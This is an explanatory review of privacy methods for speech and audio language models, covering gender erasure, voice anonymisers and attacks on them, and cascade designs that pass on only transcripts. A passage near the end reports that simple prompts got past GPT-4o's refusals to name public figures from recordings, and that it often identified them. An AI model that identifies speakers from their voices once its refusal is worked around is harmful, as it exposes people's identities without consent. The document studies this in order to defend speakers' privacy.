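A nonlinear probe can sometimes still detect gender after erasure has made the average vectors for men and women equal. Suppose that after erasure, men's vectors are either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and women's are either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained in the usual way makes the same prediction for every vector. A probe that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every man and −1 for every woman.

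Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, used LEACE to erase gender after every layer of two speech recognisers, the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Linear probes on the erased vectors performed close to chance, but a small nonlinear probe could still predict gender, especially in the early layers. When the erased vectors passed through the next early layer, a linear probe could again predict gender from the output almost as well as before erasure.

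Only the last two layers did not restore it. In the last four layers, predictions of gender were near chance at the middle positions of a recording and better mainly at the first and last frames, which often contain silence. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that transcription training removes gender information from the other positions to make room for information about words, which would leave less to erase.

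The table gives the word error rates before and after they erased gender from every layer.

| Corpus | wav2vec 2.0 Large (%) | HuBERT Large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 23.96 → 24.18 | 19.23 → 21.57 |
| LibriSpeech | 2.76 → 2.77 | 2.07 → 2.90 |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect of erasing gender as minimal, which is fair for wav2vec 2.0, but HuBERT makes 40 per cent more errors on LibriSpeech. Erasing a random direction from each layer would show whether the damage comes from losing gender or from altering the vectors 24 times. Belrose and colleagues ran this control on text models and found that it did little harm.

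In an audio language model, the vectors then pass through dozens more nonlinear layers. If developers erased gender only at the projector, the first layers of the language model might make it readable again, as the early layers of the recognisers did. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can block every nonlinear probe and leave other information intact.

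### Disguising the voice in the recording

Voice anonymisation changes the audio before any model receives it. Researchers usually judge it by whether a speaker verification system can still match the voice to the speaker, but a recording can pass this test and still reveal the speaker's gender or accent.

Rahman and colleagues therefore tested four standard anonymisers on traits as well:

- McAdams shifts the resonances of the voice.
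- STTTS transcribes the speech and synthesises it again in another voice.
- NAC rebuilds the speech with a language model that generates codec tokens.
- ASR-BN combines the original pitch and a recogniser's features with the voice of a different speaker.

The accuracies below are for one recording per person.

| Trait | Random baseline | Original | McAdams | STTTS | NAC | ASR-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
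| Gender | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Accent | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Profession | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

McAdams leaves gender fairly easy to detect. STTTS and ASR-BN reduce gender detection to about chance, but some accent information seems to survive ASR-BN. This makes sense because ASR-BN keeps features of how the speaker pronounced each sound, while STTTS passes the speech through a transcript.

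Low accuracy here doesn't prove that a trait has been removed. Rahman and colleagues trained the classifiers on undisguised speech, so accuracy may have fallen only because the anonymised speech differed from the training data. An anonymiser that always turned men's voices into women's and women's into men's would push accuracy close to zero, yet anyone who knew about the swap could still recover every speaker's gender.

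A combination of traits can also reveal who is speaking. Of the 72 celebrities in the test, 38.9 per cent had a combination of gender, age group, nationality and profession that was unique within the group. Rahman and colleagues tried to identify people by matching the traits predicted from one disguised recording with those predicted from each person's undisguised recordings. They report identifying 18 to 29 per cent of speakers, depending on the anonymiser, compared with 33 per cent without a disguise and 1.4 per cent by guessing.

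Those rates need checking, because a related result looks impossible. When the attacker matches predictions against people's true traits, the attacker succeeds only if all four predictions are right, so the success rate can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest trait. For STTTS, the hardest trait is profession, with 26 per cent accuracy, but the reported success rate is 38 per cent. The calculation may leave out speakers whose predicted traits matched nobody.

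An attacker who has the anonymiser can recognise more speakers by training on its output. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a speaker-recognition network on speech disguised with ASR-BN. They also argue that the equal error rate is a poor measure of privacy, since an attacker may need to recognise only a few people with near certainty. With 30 reference recordings per person, two ways of comparing voices had almost the same equal error rate, about 36 and 35 per cent. At a threshold that accepted only one in 10,000 pairs of different speakers, comparing a recording with the average of the references recognised 0.18 per cent of the true matches, while using the closest single reference recognised 18.83 per cent.

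That second figure is uncertain. The threshold depends on about five of the roughly 50,000 different-speaker pairs in the test. Tsaprazlis and colleagues also disguised each recording four times. If the references included another version of the test recording, the closest match could reflect the same words and intonation instead of the speaker's voice.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues also report that simple classifiers recovered gender and accent almost perfectly after anonymisation, but give no accuracy figures. They chose the replacement voices by gender and accent. If the replacements had the same gender and accent as the original speakers, the classifiers may have detected the replacements' traits rather than the original speakers'. A fairer test would pick replacement voices at random and train the classifiers on the anonymised speech.

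### Giving the system only what it needs

He and colleagues propose avoiding much of this problem by withholding the speaker's voice from the language model. They apply the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that each part of a system should get only the access it needs. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need access to the microphone.

One proposal is for developers of voice assistants to ask whether the task needs audio at all and, if so, which parts of it. An assistant that carries out spoken commands needs only the words, so a cascade, which transcribes the speech and passes on only the text, is enough. A pronunciation tutor needs the sounds and intonation, but not necessarily the features that identify the speaker.

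He and colleagues trace the direct-audio design to models that process images. Describing a picture in words loses much of what a user might ask about, so giving the language model the image itself clearly helps. A transcript of speech, however, preserves most of what many tasks need.

The main alternative is refusal training, which seems mostly to hide a model's ability to identify speakers. A study by He and colleagues found that simple prompts got around GPT-4o's refusals. Asked to name 12 public figures from recordings published after its training data ended, GPT-4o refused at most 16.1 per cent of the requests for any one person. When it answered, its accuracy ranged from 11.5 per cent for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100 per cent for Donald Trump. A language model that never receives the voice can't use it to identify anyone, whatever the prompt.

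A transcript loses tone and emphasis. "Fine" can express agreement or irritation, but a cascade's language model receives the same word either way. This loss matters, although Qwen2-Audio's weak emotion results in Billa's tests suggest that current models don't always make good use of the extra information. Developers could also add a short tone label to the transcript, which would pass on much less information than the full recording.

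A cascade may also work less well for people with some accents, because the language model can't check the audio when the recogniser gets a word wrong. The recogniser can still use the accent, though, and passing on several possible transcripts would let the language model choose the one that fits the context. Models that receive audio directly won't necessarily do better, because they also rely on components that make more errors for some groups. Disguising the voice before recognition could be worse for people with these accents if it blurs their pronunciation.

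Finally, transcripts can reveal who is speaking. GPT-4o could name the public figure in some clips from the words alone, so He and colleagues had to discard those clips. Such clues are probably weaker for people whose speeches and interviews aren't online, although anyone may mention their name, job or home town. LLaMA's poor guesses at gender from transcripts suggest that everyday wording reveals much less than the voice does. A cascade therefore gives the language model less information about a speaker but doesn't make the speaker anonymous.

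### Ranking the options

The table starts with the option that keeps the most speaker information from the language model.

| Option | What it removes | Main cost | Tested in a full assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Everything except clues in the transcript | Tone, emphasis and pronunciation | Yes, in widely used products |
| Anonymised audio | Often gender and much of identity, with accent less certain | Altered speech, and protection that may fail against an attacker who has the anonymiser | No |
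| Deleting hundreds of dimensions | Most speaker identity that a linear probe can read | More errors on speech sounds | No, only in an encoder |
| Erasing one trait | What linear probes can read of that trait | From almost nothing to 40 per cent more transcription errors | No, only in speech recognisers |
| Refusal training | Little or nothing, as far as the evidence shows | Refusals of some legitimate requests | Yes |

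The order of the middle three is a judgement, because no study has compared them on the same speech against the same attacker. Anonymisation ranks above deleting dimensions because it acts before the model computes anything, so later layers have less information from which to reconstruct the voice. He et al. describe the use of anonymisation with audio language models as unexplored.

The cascade is the best choice for an assistant that only answers questions or carries out commands, since it removes the most speaker information and developers already know how to build it. A pronunciation tutor has no equally good option. STTTS could hide the learner's voice, but the synthesised speech would lose their mistakes. ASR-BN might preserve the mistakes, along with the accent that helps to identify the learner.
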